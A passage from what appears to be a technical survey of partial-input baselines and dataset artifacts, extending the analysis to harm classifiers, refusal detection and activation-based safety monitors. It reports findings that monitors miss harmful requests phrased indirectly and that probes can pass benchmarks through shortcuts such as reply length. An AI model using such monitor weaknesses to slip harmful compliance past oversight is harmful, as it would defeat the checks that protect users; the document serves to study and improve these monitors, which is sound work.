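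BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report in *HellaSwag* that it still scored 74.8% without the context, and 60.4% when the words within each ending were also shuffled. They then reran the filter on endings from the same language model, using BERT as the classifier, and its accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. The generated endings differed from human ones in ways that BERT could detect and the original filter could not, so filtering them could not have removed those differences.

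HellaSwag, which replaced SWAG, used a better language model to write the endings and BERT to filter them. BERT scored 47.3% on it and people scored 95.6%. Like SWAG, it has become a weaker test over time. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HellaSwag's endings alone, and it scored 87%. They did the same with GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset on which models prompted with only the endings do worse than on the original. The trained model scored 93%, so the cleaning had made the endings easier for a trained classifier to tell apart.

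A later method, AFLite, removes examples instead of rewriting them. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) represented each SNLI pair with features from RoBERTa, trained many simple linear classifiers on random subsets, and counted how often they labeled each held-out pair correctly. They deleted the most predictable pairs and repeated the process until 92,000 of the 550,000 training examples remained. The table gives accuracy in percent.

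| | Original SNLI | Random subset of 92,000 | Filtered subset of 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The random subset shows that less data explains only a small part of the drop. But a hypothesis-only score of 48.5% on a three-way task suggests that cues remain, and the human score fell by ten points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also have removed examples that were simply easy. Filtering makes a dataset hard for the models that did the filtering and for similar models. As Feng and colleagues said of SWAG, the result may be just difficult enough to make the baselines fail, while a better model finds what they missed.

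### Whether the full-input model takes the shortcut

Researchers have to test a model trained on both sentences to find out whether it relies on the hypothesis. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) kept the sentence that contained the cue and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. They chose test examples that a partial-input RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, since those were the most likely to contain artifacts. One hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this because she is walking the ox through a green field. The edited premise puts her on the ox's back in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

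They made 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. One author edited the examples and another labeled them without seeing the intended answers, and the two mostly agreed. For the SNLI half, the table shows the percentage of examples to which a RoBERTa model trained on both sentences gave the new label. Each cell covers 50 examples.

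| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73%, and it scored 75% to 76% on the related task. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have repeated its old answer and got nearly all the examples with edited premises wrong. Simple word cues in those premises don't explain the result, because a bag-of-words model given both sentences scored 16% on the SNLI half. So RoBERTa uses the premise, even after training on a dataset where the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label.

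Accuracy was only 42% on examples edited from neutral to entailment, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe it as consistently above 70%. With 50 examples, the margin of error is too small to explain the gap between this cell and the others. RoBERTa doesn't have a general problem recognizing entailment in edited examples, since it scored 90% when the original label was contradiction. A more likely explanation is that crowdworkers tend to add details to neutral hypotheses. RoBERTa may have learned to associate such details with "neutral" and kept predicting that label even when the new premise supplied them. It also scored 91% on the ordinary test set, so an average of 73% on the edited examples is consistent with a model that relies partly on the hypothesis alone but also uses the premise.

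Writing examples by hand limits how much a study can cover. Elazar and colleagues automated the idea with their counterfactual attentiveness test, which gives each hypothesis the premise of another example chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should normally be neutral. The test therefore takes the cases in which the model had answered something other than neutral, and counts how often the answer changes:

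$$A = \Pr\left[\,M(x_1', x_2) \neq M(x_1, x_2) \;\middle|\; M(x_1, x_2) \neq \text{neutral}\,\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model's answer, $x_2$ is the hypothesis, $x_1$ is its own premise and $x_1'$ is the borrowed one. The test needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals. A researcher could swap prompts in the same way to test a safety probe.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a small inference dataset with weak hypothesis cues, models changed between 97% and 100% of their answers. On MultiNLI, where a hypothesis-only model could score 62%, they changed only 47% to 82%. If a model still predicts "contradiction" after the premise is replaced with an unrelated sentence, it is evidently not getting that answer from the premise.

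Models sometimes used the full input even on datasets where partial-input baselines scored high. On reading comprehension datasets, these baselines beat the majority answer by 32 to 71 points, yet models with the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the question-only models still received a random passage with the correct answer inserted. They could therefore score well by spotting the answer that didn't belong, which is a different skill from answering without a passage.

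GPT-3's results were more worrying. With no worked examples in its prompt, it scored 54% on MultiNLI and changed 93% of its answers when the premise changed. With three sets of examples, its accuracy rose to 77%, but it changed only 62% of its answers. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this drop. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized parts of the benchmark.

A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would easily pass Elazar and colleagues' test, because random pairs rarely share any. The test also doesn't cover the cases that the model had called neutral. And it didn't work on SNLI, where only 70% of random pairs were really neutral, because many captions mention a man, a woman or a boy and readers assume that both sentences mean the same person. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Srikanth and Rudinger found that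 a model mostly followed the context on SNLI, while Elazar and colleagues found models that often didn't on MultiNLI.

Deleting the context from a trained model's input gives results that are harder to interpret. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the context from HellaSwag questions or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, and about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. A model that used the context perfectly would also give the same answer twice whenever the endings alone pointed to the right one, so the 68% doesn't by itself show that the models ignored the context. Repeated mistakes are better evidence of that, because the context didn't correct them. Llama 3.2 1B chose the same wrong ending with and without the context on 26% of the questions. For the much larger Qwen 2.5 32B, the figure was 12%.

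### Working out the missing part

A capable language model can also infer the part it hasn't seen, as in the soda-can example. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open language models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer, by up to 33 points. The models had no training on the task beyond a few examples in the prompt.

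Balepur and colleagues tested several explanations. To check for memorization, they removed all useful information from the options, for example by making all four identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. The researchers then had the models judge each option separately. This worked less well than showing them all the options together, both on ARC (school science questions) and on MMLU (questions from many exam subjects). The models were apparently comparing the options, not just recognizing phrases that tend to be right.

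Finally, they asked the models to write the missing question and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU this was about as accurate as choosing an option directly. The researchers read 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 wrote an answerable question and chose the correct option, and in 42% of them its question meant the same as the original. When the model chose wrongly, its question never meant the same as the original. But the two methods agreed only moderately on which items they got right, so inferring the question can't explain all of the models' success.

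The follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), used 12 newer models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 scored 56% on ARC without the questions. One of the researchers sorted 180 reasoning traces by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and these cues were associated with wrong answers. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly.

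A reasoning trace is a model's account of how it got its answer, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces as tentative evidence, although the traces passed three standard checks, including one in which they mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. The researchers also can't rule out that the models had seen the benchmarks in training. Even so, the traces can help identify faulty items. On a question about which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, a model chose the car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

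The choice of classifier matters because a large language model that labels replies correctly without the prompts may be inferring the requests from the replies. The bag-of-words classifiers of 2018 could not reconstruct a premise, so their success came from the wording of the hypotheses. Running a simple classifier on the same replies would help show how much of the language model's accuracy depends on inferring the requests, because the simple classifier can label replies only by their wording.

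### Whether the model fails on other data

Only results on other data can show this, and their cause is often hard to identify. After training on SWAG, BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG but only 34.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25%. Part of HellaSwag comes from the same collection of video captions as SWAG, so BERT had evidently learned little from SWAG that carried over. But Zellers and colleagues had selected HellaSwag's wrong endings because they fooled BERT, which made it an unusually hard test.

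Le Bras and colleagues have better evidence, because they changed the training data and kept the test the same. The test, HANS, contains pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. For instance, "The judge near the lawyer slept" contains the words "the lawyer slept" but doesn't mean that the lawyer did. On these pairs, RoBERTa scored 28% after training on all of SNLI and 46% after training on the third that AFLite kept. Training on a random third gave only 20%, so removing predictable examples clearly helped.

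HANS targets word overlap, which a classifier can detect only by comparing the two sentences, and AFLite uses features of both, so it doesn't follow that hypothesis-only cues were to blame. On two other sets of challenge tests, the model trained on filtered data scored within three points of the one trained on all of SNLI, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

A shortcut can also keep working on new data. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates but about different scenes. The model's score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, because the new questions had the same regularities as the test. The cues in crowdworkers' hypotheses also carried over to hypotheses written by GPT-4. A shortcut fails where the cue is missing or points to the wrong answer. A probe that relies on reply length could therefore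 pass on every benchmark made by the same method and fail on real traffic.

### Conclusions that each result permits

The table applies to any input with two parts, such as a prompt and a reply. "Context" means the part that the partial-input classifier doesn't get.

| Result | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A trained partial-input classifier beats guessing | That part predicts the label in this dataset | Whether the cue is an artifact or real evidence, and whether a full-input model relies on it |
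| A trained partial-input classifier does no better than guessing | This classifier found no usable cue in that part | Whether a stronger classifier would find one, and whether there is a cue in the combination |
| Each part alone is at chance, but a full-input model scores high | The model combines the two parts | Whether it does the intended task or uses something like the code words |
| The full-input model's answer changes correctly when the context changes | The model uses the context on those examples | Whether it does so on other examples, and whether it uses more than word overlap |
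| The full-input model's answer stays the same when it should change | On those examples, the context does not determine the answer | Whether this causes errors on the data the model will meet in use |
| The full-input model does badly on a new dataset | What it learned does not carry over to that dataset | Whether the missing cue or some other difference caused the drop |

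## Which harm labels need both prompt and response, and what the prompt alone predicts

A good score from a hypothesis-only classifier is suspicious because entailment is a relation between two sentences, and the classifier sees only one. Many harm labels don't depend on both the prompt and the response. A request for help with poisoning a neighbor is harmful whatever the model replies, so a classifier that recognizes it without reading the reply isn't using a shortcut. Even when a label depends on both, a prompt-only classifier can score far above chance on a dataset without artifacts.

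### What the annotators judge

A prompt label is a judgment of the request, a response label is a judgment of the reply by itself, and an interaction label is a judgment of the reply as an answer to that request. The input that a partial-input test withholds depends on which label the classifier has to predict.

| Label | Prompt-only test | Response-only test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt label | Withholds nothing that the annotator judged | Withholds everything that the annotator judged |
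| Response label | Withholds everything that the annotator judged | Withholds nothing that the annotator judged |
| Interaction label | Withholds the reply, which the annotator also needed | Withholds the request, which the annotator also needed |

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a moderation tool and dataset with separate labels for harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. The refusal label is needed because a reply can be harmless whether or not it refuses. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer is harmless, and so is a refusal that mistakes the question for one about violence.

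When the label describes only the prompt, the prompt-only test is the task itself, and a high score is what the developer wants. The dataset may still contain shortcuts, for example if all the harmful prompts come from one collection, but this test can't reveal them. To find them, a developer has to withhold something else, such as word order. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared monitors that read activations with a classifier that only counts words and adjacent word pairs in the prompt. On reworded prompts, the word-counting classifier ranked prompts by harmfulness better than Latent Guard, a published activation monitor, in all 15 models they tested. This was not a partial-input test, because both methods had the whole prompt and differed in how simply they processed it.

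A label that depends only on the response is just as easy to define. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) measures harm from the reply alone, taking the highest of 13 category scores from OpenAI's moderation service. The labeling instructions in *ExpGuard* (2026) come close to this, directing the labeler to the reply, "using the user prompt only as context when absolutely necessary". In one worked example, the reply to a harmless request says that only idiots who can't cook would ask such a thing, and it counts as harassment. A prompt can predict a label like this only through its effect on what the model writes.

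*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used an interaction label. Annotators judged each question and answer as a whole and labelled the pair safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, so a risky question with a good answer could make a safe pair. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the harmful request and useful. It also reproduces published judging instructions, including a stricter rule that a reply is safe whenever the request is not harmful. The insult in *ExpGuard* would be safe under that rule.

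The same rule can enter a dataset through the labeling procedure. For *AEGIS2.0* (2025), Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues had annotators vote on each conversation as a whole, and used the majority vote as the prompt label. If the vote was "safe", the reply was automatically labeled safe. If it was "unsafe", three language models judged the reply separately, since it might be a refusal. So a reply in this dataset can be unsafe only if its prompt is labeled unsafe. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar rule into the classifier, which changes its verdict on the reply to "safe" whenever it detects a refusal.

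Some harm labels are closer to entailment because they depend on the prompt and the response together. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels replies from Replika, a companion chatbot, relative to the user's preceding message, because a reply that supports someone with a minor worry can harm someone in acute danger. For example, "You deserve a rest from all this" is kind to a tired student but dangerous to a person who has just mentioned suicide.

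### A harmful request and a compliant reply

Interaction labels often have a simpler structure than the Replika ones. A pair is harmful if the request is harmful and the reply complies with it. This condition is a conjunction, so each part is informative about the label by itself.

Suppose half of all requests are harmful and half of all replies comply, and that the two are independent. All four combinations are then equally common:

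| | Reply complies | Reply refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful, 25% of pairs | Safe, 25% of pairs |
| Harmless request | Safe, 25% of pairs | Safe, 25% of pairs |

Now take a classifier that recognizes harmful requests perfectly and knows nothing about the replies. It gives every pair in the top row a score of 1 and every pair in the bottom row a score of 0. To find its AUROC, compare a random harmful pair with a random safe one. The harmful pair always scores 1. Two times in three, the safe pair has a harmless request and scores 0, so the order is right. One time in three, the safe pair is a refused harmful request that also scores 1, and a tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore

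$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

There is no artifact anywhere in this dataset. The classifier scores 0.83 because a harmful request is part of what makes a pair harmful.

Accuracy, the measure researchers used for most hypothesis-only results, would not show this at all. Always answering "safe" is right for 75% of the pairs, and the prompt reader can't do better, because only half of the harmful requests lead to harmful pairs. Its AUPRC, however, is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for random scores.

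In the dataset with code words in the premise and hypothesis, each part alone was at chance and the two together gave the answer. The conjunction lies between that case and a label that one part settles. In bits, with $Y$ for the label, $P$ for whether the request is harmful and $R$ for whether the reply complies,

$$I(Y;P) = I(Y;R) \approx 0.31, \qquad I(Y;P,R) \approx 0.81$$

Knowing the prompt removes a bit more than a third of the uncertainty about the label. A harmless request or a refusal is enough to show that a pair is safe, but showing that a pair is harmful requires reading both the prompt and the response.

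For other proportions, let $q$ be the share of requests that are harmful and $c$ the share of those harmful requests with which the model complies. A perfect reader of the prompt label then scores

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{q(1-c)}{2(1-qc)}, \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = c$$

The fraction is half the share of safe pairs that have a harmful request, since those are the ties. The score varies a great deal with the makeup of the dataset:

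| Harmful requests | Compliance with them | Harmful pairs | AUROC from the prompt label | AUPRC from the prompt label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row most resembles ordinary traffic. Nearly every safe pair has a harmless request, so a detector that uses only the prompt has an almost perfect AUROC, even though half of its alarms are wrong. In the last row, every request is harmful, so the prompt label can't distinguish safe pairs from harmful ones.

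Real datasets differ in the same way. Part of the *WildGuard* training data is close to the invented example. Rao and colleagues paired each of 17,821 synthetic prompts, 59% of them harmful, with a refusal and a compliant reply. If a pair counts as harmful when a harmful prompt gets a compliant reply, scoring each pair by its prompt's label alone would give an AUROC of 0.79. *HarmMetric Eval* is like the last row. Every prompt in it is harmful, and Yang and colleagues gave each one the same mix of harmful and harmless replies, so a prompt-only classifier can't get an AUROC above 0.5.

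A prompt-only AUROC of 0.8 could therefore be alarming in one dataset and unremarkable in another. It should be compared with the score the prompt alone would give if the dataset had no artifacts, which is rarely 0.5. If each pair has both a prompt label and an interaction label, a developer can roughly estimate that score from how often each combination of labels occurs.

### When the request affects the reply

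The calculation assumes that the model complies with harmful requests at random, but real models are more likely to comply with some than with others. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors flagged refused harmful requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Indirect wording made the model more likely to answer and the monitor more likely to miss the request.

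This dependence can lower a prompt-only score. A classifier trained to detect harmful requests will tend to score the blunt ones highest, but the model refuses those, so they end up in safe pairs. In the invented example, if the classifier scored every refused harmful request above every answered one, its AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 0.67. The dependence can also raise the score of a classifier trained on interaction labels, because that classifier can learn which requests the model tends to answer. If it predicted this perfectly, its AUROC would be 1.0. That is possible in principle for a single model that always picks its most likely next word, because the prompt then determines the reply.

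To remove the advantage of knowing the prompt label, a developer can score only the pairs with harmful requests. If compliance were random, a prompt-only classifier would get 0.5 on those pairs. A higher score would mean that the prompts predict compliance, either because some requests are harder for the model to refuse or because of how the data was assembled. For example, the compliant replies might have come from one set of prompts and the refusals from another. Giving every prompt one compliant reply and one refusal, as Rao and colleagues did, rules out both explanations.

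Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar similarly hold the harm label fixed, and also control for how many other models refuse the same prompt. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, still predicted which prompts a given model would refuse, without access to that model's activations. The odds of refusal were almost twice as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in the classifier's score. This is another sign that prompt text contains information about compliance that the yes-or-no harm label leaves out.

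Probes have a further advantage over text classifiers because the model's activations may represent what it is about to do. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar read activations at the last token of the request and the last token before the reply. They compared models on prompts that one refused and another answered, because a score that depends only on the request can't track both decisions. At the end of the request, the scores were largely the same across models. Just before the reply, they tracked each model's decision to refuse or answer.

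Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, made direct use of this. They trained one small network to detect harmful instructions from the model's activations and another to predict whether the model would comply. They then multiplied the two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}(x) = p_{\text{harmful instruction}}(x) \times p_{\text{compliance}}(x)$$

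Han and colleagues report an F1 score above 90% for predicting unsafe replies before the model writes them. An interaction label depends on both the prompt and the reply, so if a probe can predict one from the prompt's activations, it may be using information in them about the reply the model is about to write. A prompt-only text classifier would not have that information.

### The same prompts, seven models

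Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct comparison of prompt and interaction labels in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which produced 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. The prompt labels, benign or malicious, came from the datasets that supplied the prompts. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite assigned the interaction labels, marking a pair positive if the reply complied with a malicious intent. Two people checked 1,050 of these labels. They agreed with Gemini on 95% and 93% of them and with each other on 93%.

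While 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, 1,535 pairs, or 3.66%, were harmful. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance given the two labels' frequencies and 1 is perfect agreement.

These numbers are low mostly because harmful replies were rare, not because the prompt label is nearly worthless. Even if every harmful reply had followed a malicious prompt, the two labels could have agreed on only 50.7% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.065. The actual figures are so close to those limits that all but a few dozen of the 1,535 harmful replies must have followed malicious prompts. In this corpus, a malicious prompt is almost necessary for a harmful pair, as the conjunction requires, but far from sufficient, since at least 93% of replies to malicious prompts were safe.

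Whether a reply was harmful also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to reply harmfully, 159 did so for exactly one model and only 18 for all seven. On 43 prompts, all three models in the Gemma family replied harmfully and none of the others did. The share of harmful replies ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model.

A classifier that sees the prompt but not the reply or the model's name must give the same score to all seven pairs that share a prompt. Even if it flagged all the pairs from exactly the 509 prompts that drew harmful replies, only about 43% of the flagged pairs would be harmful, because on average three of the seven models replied harmfully to each of these prompts. This is enough to explain the low prompt-only precision here, without assuming an artifact or a lack of training.

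Mishra and colleagues tested five classifiers on 6,998 pairs whose prompts were not in the training data. They tested each classifier as released, and again after training it further on their own interaction labels. The table gives AUPRC. Random scores would get about 0.036, the share of harmful pairs in the test set.

| Classifier | As released, prompt only | As released, prompt and reply | Trained further, prompt only | Trained further, prompt and reply |
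|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

A classifier that predicted the malicious label perfectly would get an AUPRC of only about 0.06 on this test, and an AUROC of about 0.72. Four of the five released classifiers got AUPRCs between 0.04 and 0.07 from the prompt. We can infer little from these scores about how well they detect malicious prompts, because with so few harmful pairs, even a perfect detector of such prompts would have an AUPRC barely better than guessing.

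After further training, four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 from the prompt alone. These scores are so far above 0.06 that the classifiers must have learned which malicious prompts tend to get harmful replies. Some of what they learned is probably legitimate, but the malicious label covers two kinds of prompt. The 520 prompts from AdvBench are plainly harmful instructions, and the other 2,658 are injections, meaning attempts to override the model's earlier instructions. An injected instruction can be as innocent as a request for a poem, and a model that writes the poem has done little harm. A classifier could therefore beat 0.06 just by telling harmful instructions from innocent injections, or by recognizing a prompt's source. The released corpus records the source of each prompt, so other researchers could check how well the classifiers do within each source.

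The same four classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71 when they were also given the reply. The gain of 0.19 to 0.31 probably overstates what the replies contribute, because Mishra and colleagues trained each classifier on prompts with replies and then removed the replies for the prompt-only test. A standard partial-input test requires a classifier trained on prompts alone. They did not train one, and they acknowledge that it might do better.

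The missing training matters most for Llama Guard 3, which scored 0.052 without the reply and 0.885 with it. The other classifiers scored seven to ten times as high on the same prompts alone, so the low score must come largely from how Llama Guard handles an unfamiliar kind of input, not from a lack of information in the prompts. When the reply was absent, it flagged nearly every pair at the threshold chosen for complete replies. Mishra and colleagues suggest that it relies on the reply because its developers built it to judge prompts and replies together. That can't be the whole explanation, since WildGuard also judges both and still scored 0.379 from the prompt alone.

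The classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full AUPRC with the prompt and only the first 30% of the reply. For four of the five, most of the improvement came within the first 10%. This fits well with a label that requires both a harmful request and a compliant reply. If the prompt already shows that the request is harmful, the classifier mainly has to detect whether the model complies, and a few opening words such as "I can't help with" are enough to show that it doesn't.

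### When the label covers only the reply

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) reports a weaker link between prompts and harmful replies, largely because it labeled the replies differently. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts covering four types of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with content filters off. The annotators then rated the severity of each prompt and each reply separately, so each reply had a response label rather than an interaction label.

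Models usually reduced the harm. Of the 854 prompts with some harmful content, 89% got a reply of lower severity. But the 141 harmful replies did not all follow harmful prompts:

| | Harmful reply | Safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 109 | 745 |
| Safe prompt | 32 | 364 |

Harmful replies followed 13% of harmful prompts and 8% of safe ones. As a detector of harmful replies, the prompt label has a precision of 0.128, a recall of 0.773 and an AUROC of only 0.55. A classifier given the full prompt might do better than this yes-or-no label, for example by using the severity or topic of the request.

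One of the 32 exceptions began with a neutral sentence about the thumbscrew, a torture instrument from early modern Europe. The model confirmed the fact, then described how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, and annotators rated the reply as medium-severity violence. They rated 29 of the 32 replies at the lowest harmful level and none at the highest. All seven replies at the highest level followed harmful prompts.

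Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 600 public prompts and six models, with GPT-5 assigning the labels. Grok-4 gave harmful replies to 27% of harmful prompts and 14% of safe ones, while gpt-oss-120b gave them to 7.4% of harmful prompts and 8.6% of safe ones. They warn that the grading rules counted some accurate historical or educational answers to safe prompts as violence.

Whether the thumbscrew answer counts as harmful depends on the labeling rule. If the rule treated every reply to a harmless request as safe, all 32 exceptions in the original 1,250 pairs would be labeled safe. With the same prompts and replies, the prompt label's recall would rise to 100% and its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.67.

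## Classifying the response without the prompt

A response-only classifier can succeed because the reply is itself harmful, because it shows that the model refused, or because one class of replies has a distinctive style. Harmful content is nearly always real evidence and style is usually an artifact, while whether a refusal is real evidence depends on the label. Researchers have measured style cues most thoroughly in truthfulness benchmarks, where a classifier that counts words and negations can identify many false answers without the questions.

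### Refusals, hedges and harmful content

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is legitimate evidence that a pair is safe under an interaction label, but under a prompt label it suggests that the request was harmful, because models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. A classifier trained on prompt labels but given only replies would learn to flag refusals, so its results would depend on which requests the model that wrote the replies tends to refuse.

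Even for an interaction label, detecting refusals can be anything from sufficient to useless. Suppose that harmful requests are a share $q$ of all requests, and that the model answers every harmless request and a share $c$ of the harmful ones. A classifier that can tell whether a reply complies, and nothing else, then scores

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1-q}{2(1-qc)}$$

The fraction is half the share of safe pairs in which the model complied, because those pairs tie with the harmful ones. The table assumes that the model answers half of the harmful requests. The last column repeats the prompt label's scores for comparison.

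| Harmful requests | AUROC from compliance alone | AUROC from the prompt label alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.997 |

A good refusal detector would look like a perfect harm detector on a benchmark containing only harmful requests. It would be almost worthless in ordinary traffic, because nearly all compliant replies there answer harmless requests.

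A list of refusal phrases isn't a very good refusal detector. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar read the openings of twelve replies that phrase matching had counted as answers but an activation monitor had flagged. Two were refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Asked for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, for example, Qwen3-8B replied that no credible scientific evidence supported the claim. About half of the twelve hedged, added disclaimers or answered a sanitised version of the request, and only three or four complied outright. Twelve replies selected in this way can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show why compliance is hard to label. A hedged answer that leaves out the dangerous details would count as harmless under a rule that only useful replies can be harmful, but might count as harmful under a looser rule.

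Other phrases merely accompany safe replies. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) lists apologies, citations of sources and offers of other help. Models often apologise when they refuse, and safe replies about misinformation often cite sources. The study tested whether language models that judge safety rely on such cues by adding the same apology, citation or offer to every reply. It also reworded replies to make them longer without changing the meaning. These changes should not have affected the judgements, but the models were not robust to them. An apology is therefore useful evidence when it introduces a refusal, but an artifact when the reply goes on to answer the request.

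Length and formatting are weaker cues of the same kind. A long reply with numbered steps suggests that the model complied, but recipes have numbered steps too. Length and formatting are artifacts for a response label unless the labeling rules mention them.

A response label measures harmful content in the response. That content is usually also legitimate evidence for an interaction label, unless the rules treat every response to a harmless request as safe. It is indirect evidence for a prompt label, since the response may reveal what the user asked for.

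### TruthfulQA without the questions

The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions, such as what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Researchers also use its answers to train truth probes. The original multiple-choice version gave one correct answer and several wrong ones for each question. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja used two simple tricks to find many of the correct answers with the question hidden.

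The first trick is to rule out any answer that implies another one, because only one answer can be correct. If "Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, for example, "water can be turned into wine" would be correct too. The second trick is to choose the odd one out, because the wrong answers are often variations on the same misconception. A decision tree that applied both tricks perfectly could reach 79.6% on 256 questions, compared with 22.4% for guessing, though Turner later noted that a labeling mistake might have made the 79.6% slightly too high. In practice, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro decided which answers implied others and which was the odd one out, and the tree scored 66.6%, which was still above the 60% that GPT-4 scored when it was released.

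TruthfulQA's developers responded with a binary-choice version that pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer, similar in format and length where possible. They doubted that models had exploited the old format, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new one. This is weak evidence, since guessing also scores higher with two options than with five or six. The revision makes both tricks useless, because they depend on comparing several options. It does not address cues within a single answer, which are the ones a probe reading one reply at a time could learn.

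Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested the binary version for such cues. They reduced each answer to six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- the average length of its tokens
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

A logistic regression on these features labeled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. It had no access to the questions and could not represent what an answer means.

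Most of the signal came from negation. Without the two negation features, AUROC fell to 0.592. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly appropriate, because the questions are about misconceptions and "nothing happens" is often the truth. But the association comes from the choice of questions. A truth probe that relied on negation would do well on TruthfulQA but badly on ordinary facts, most of which are not denials.

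A more capable classifier can do better without the questions by using facts it has learned. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the answers alone, and it reached 83% on the binary version. Many TruthfulQA answers restate the question, as in "No, water cannot be turned into wine", so a model that has learned the fact can judge the answer without the question. Some of the 83% therefore probably comes from factual knowledge, but the 68.9% can't, because the six features don't represent any facts.

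Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks. HaluEval QA, where the task is to label an answer as accurate or hallucinated (invented by a model), had by far the strongest cues, with an AUROC of 0.973. Its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja found that calling every answer of more than 27 characters a hallucination was right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5, given the question and the relevant facts, scored 62.6%. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same flaw because it copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA.

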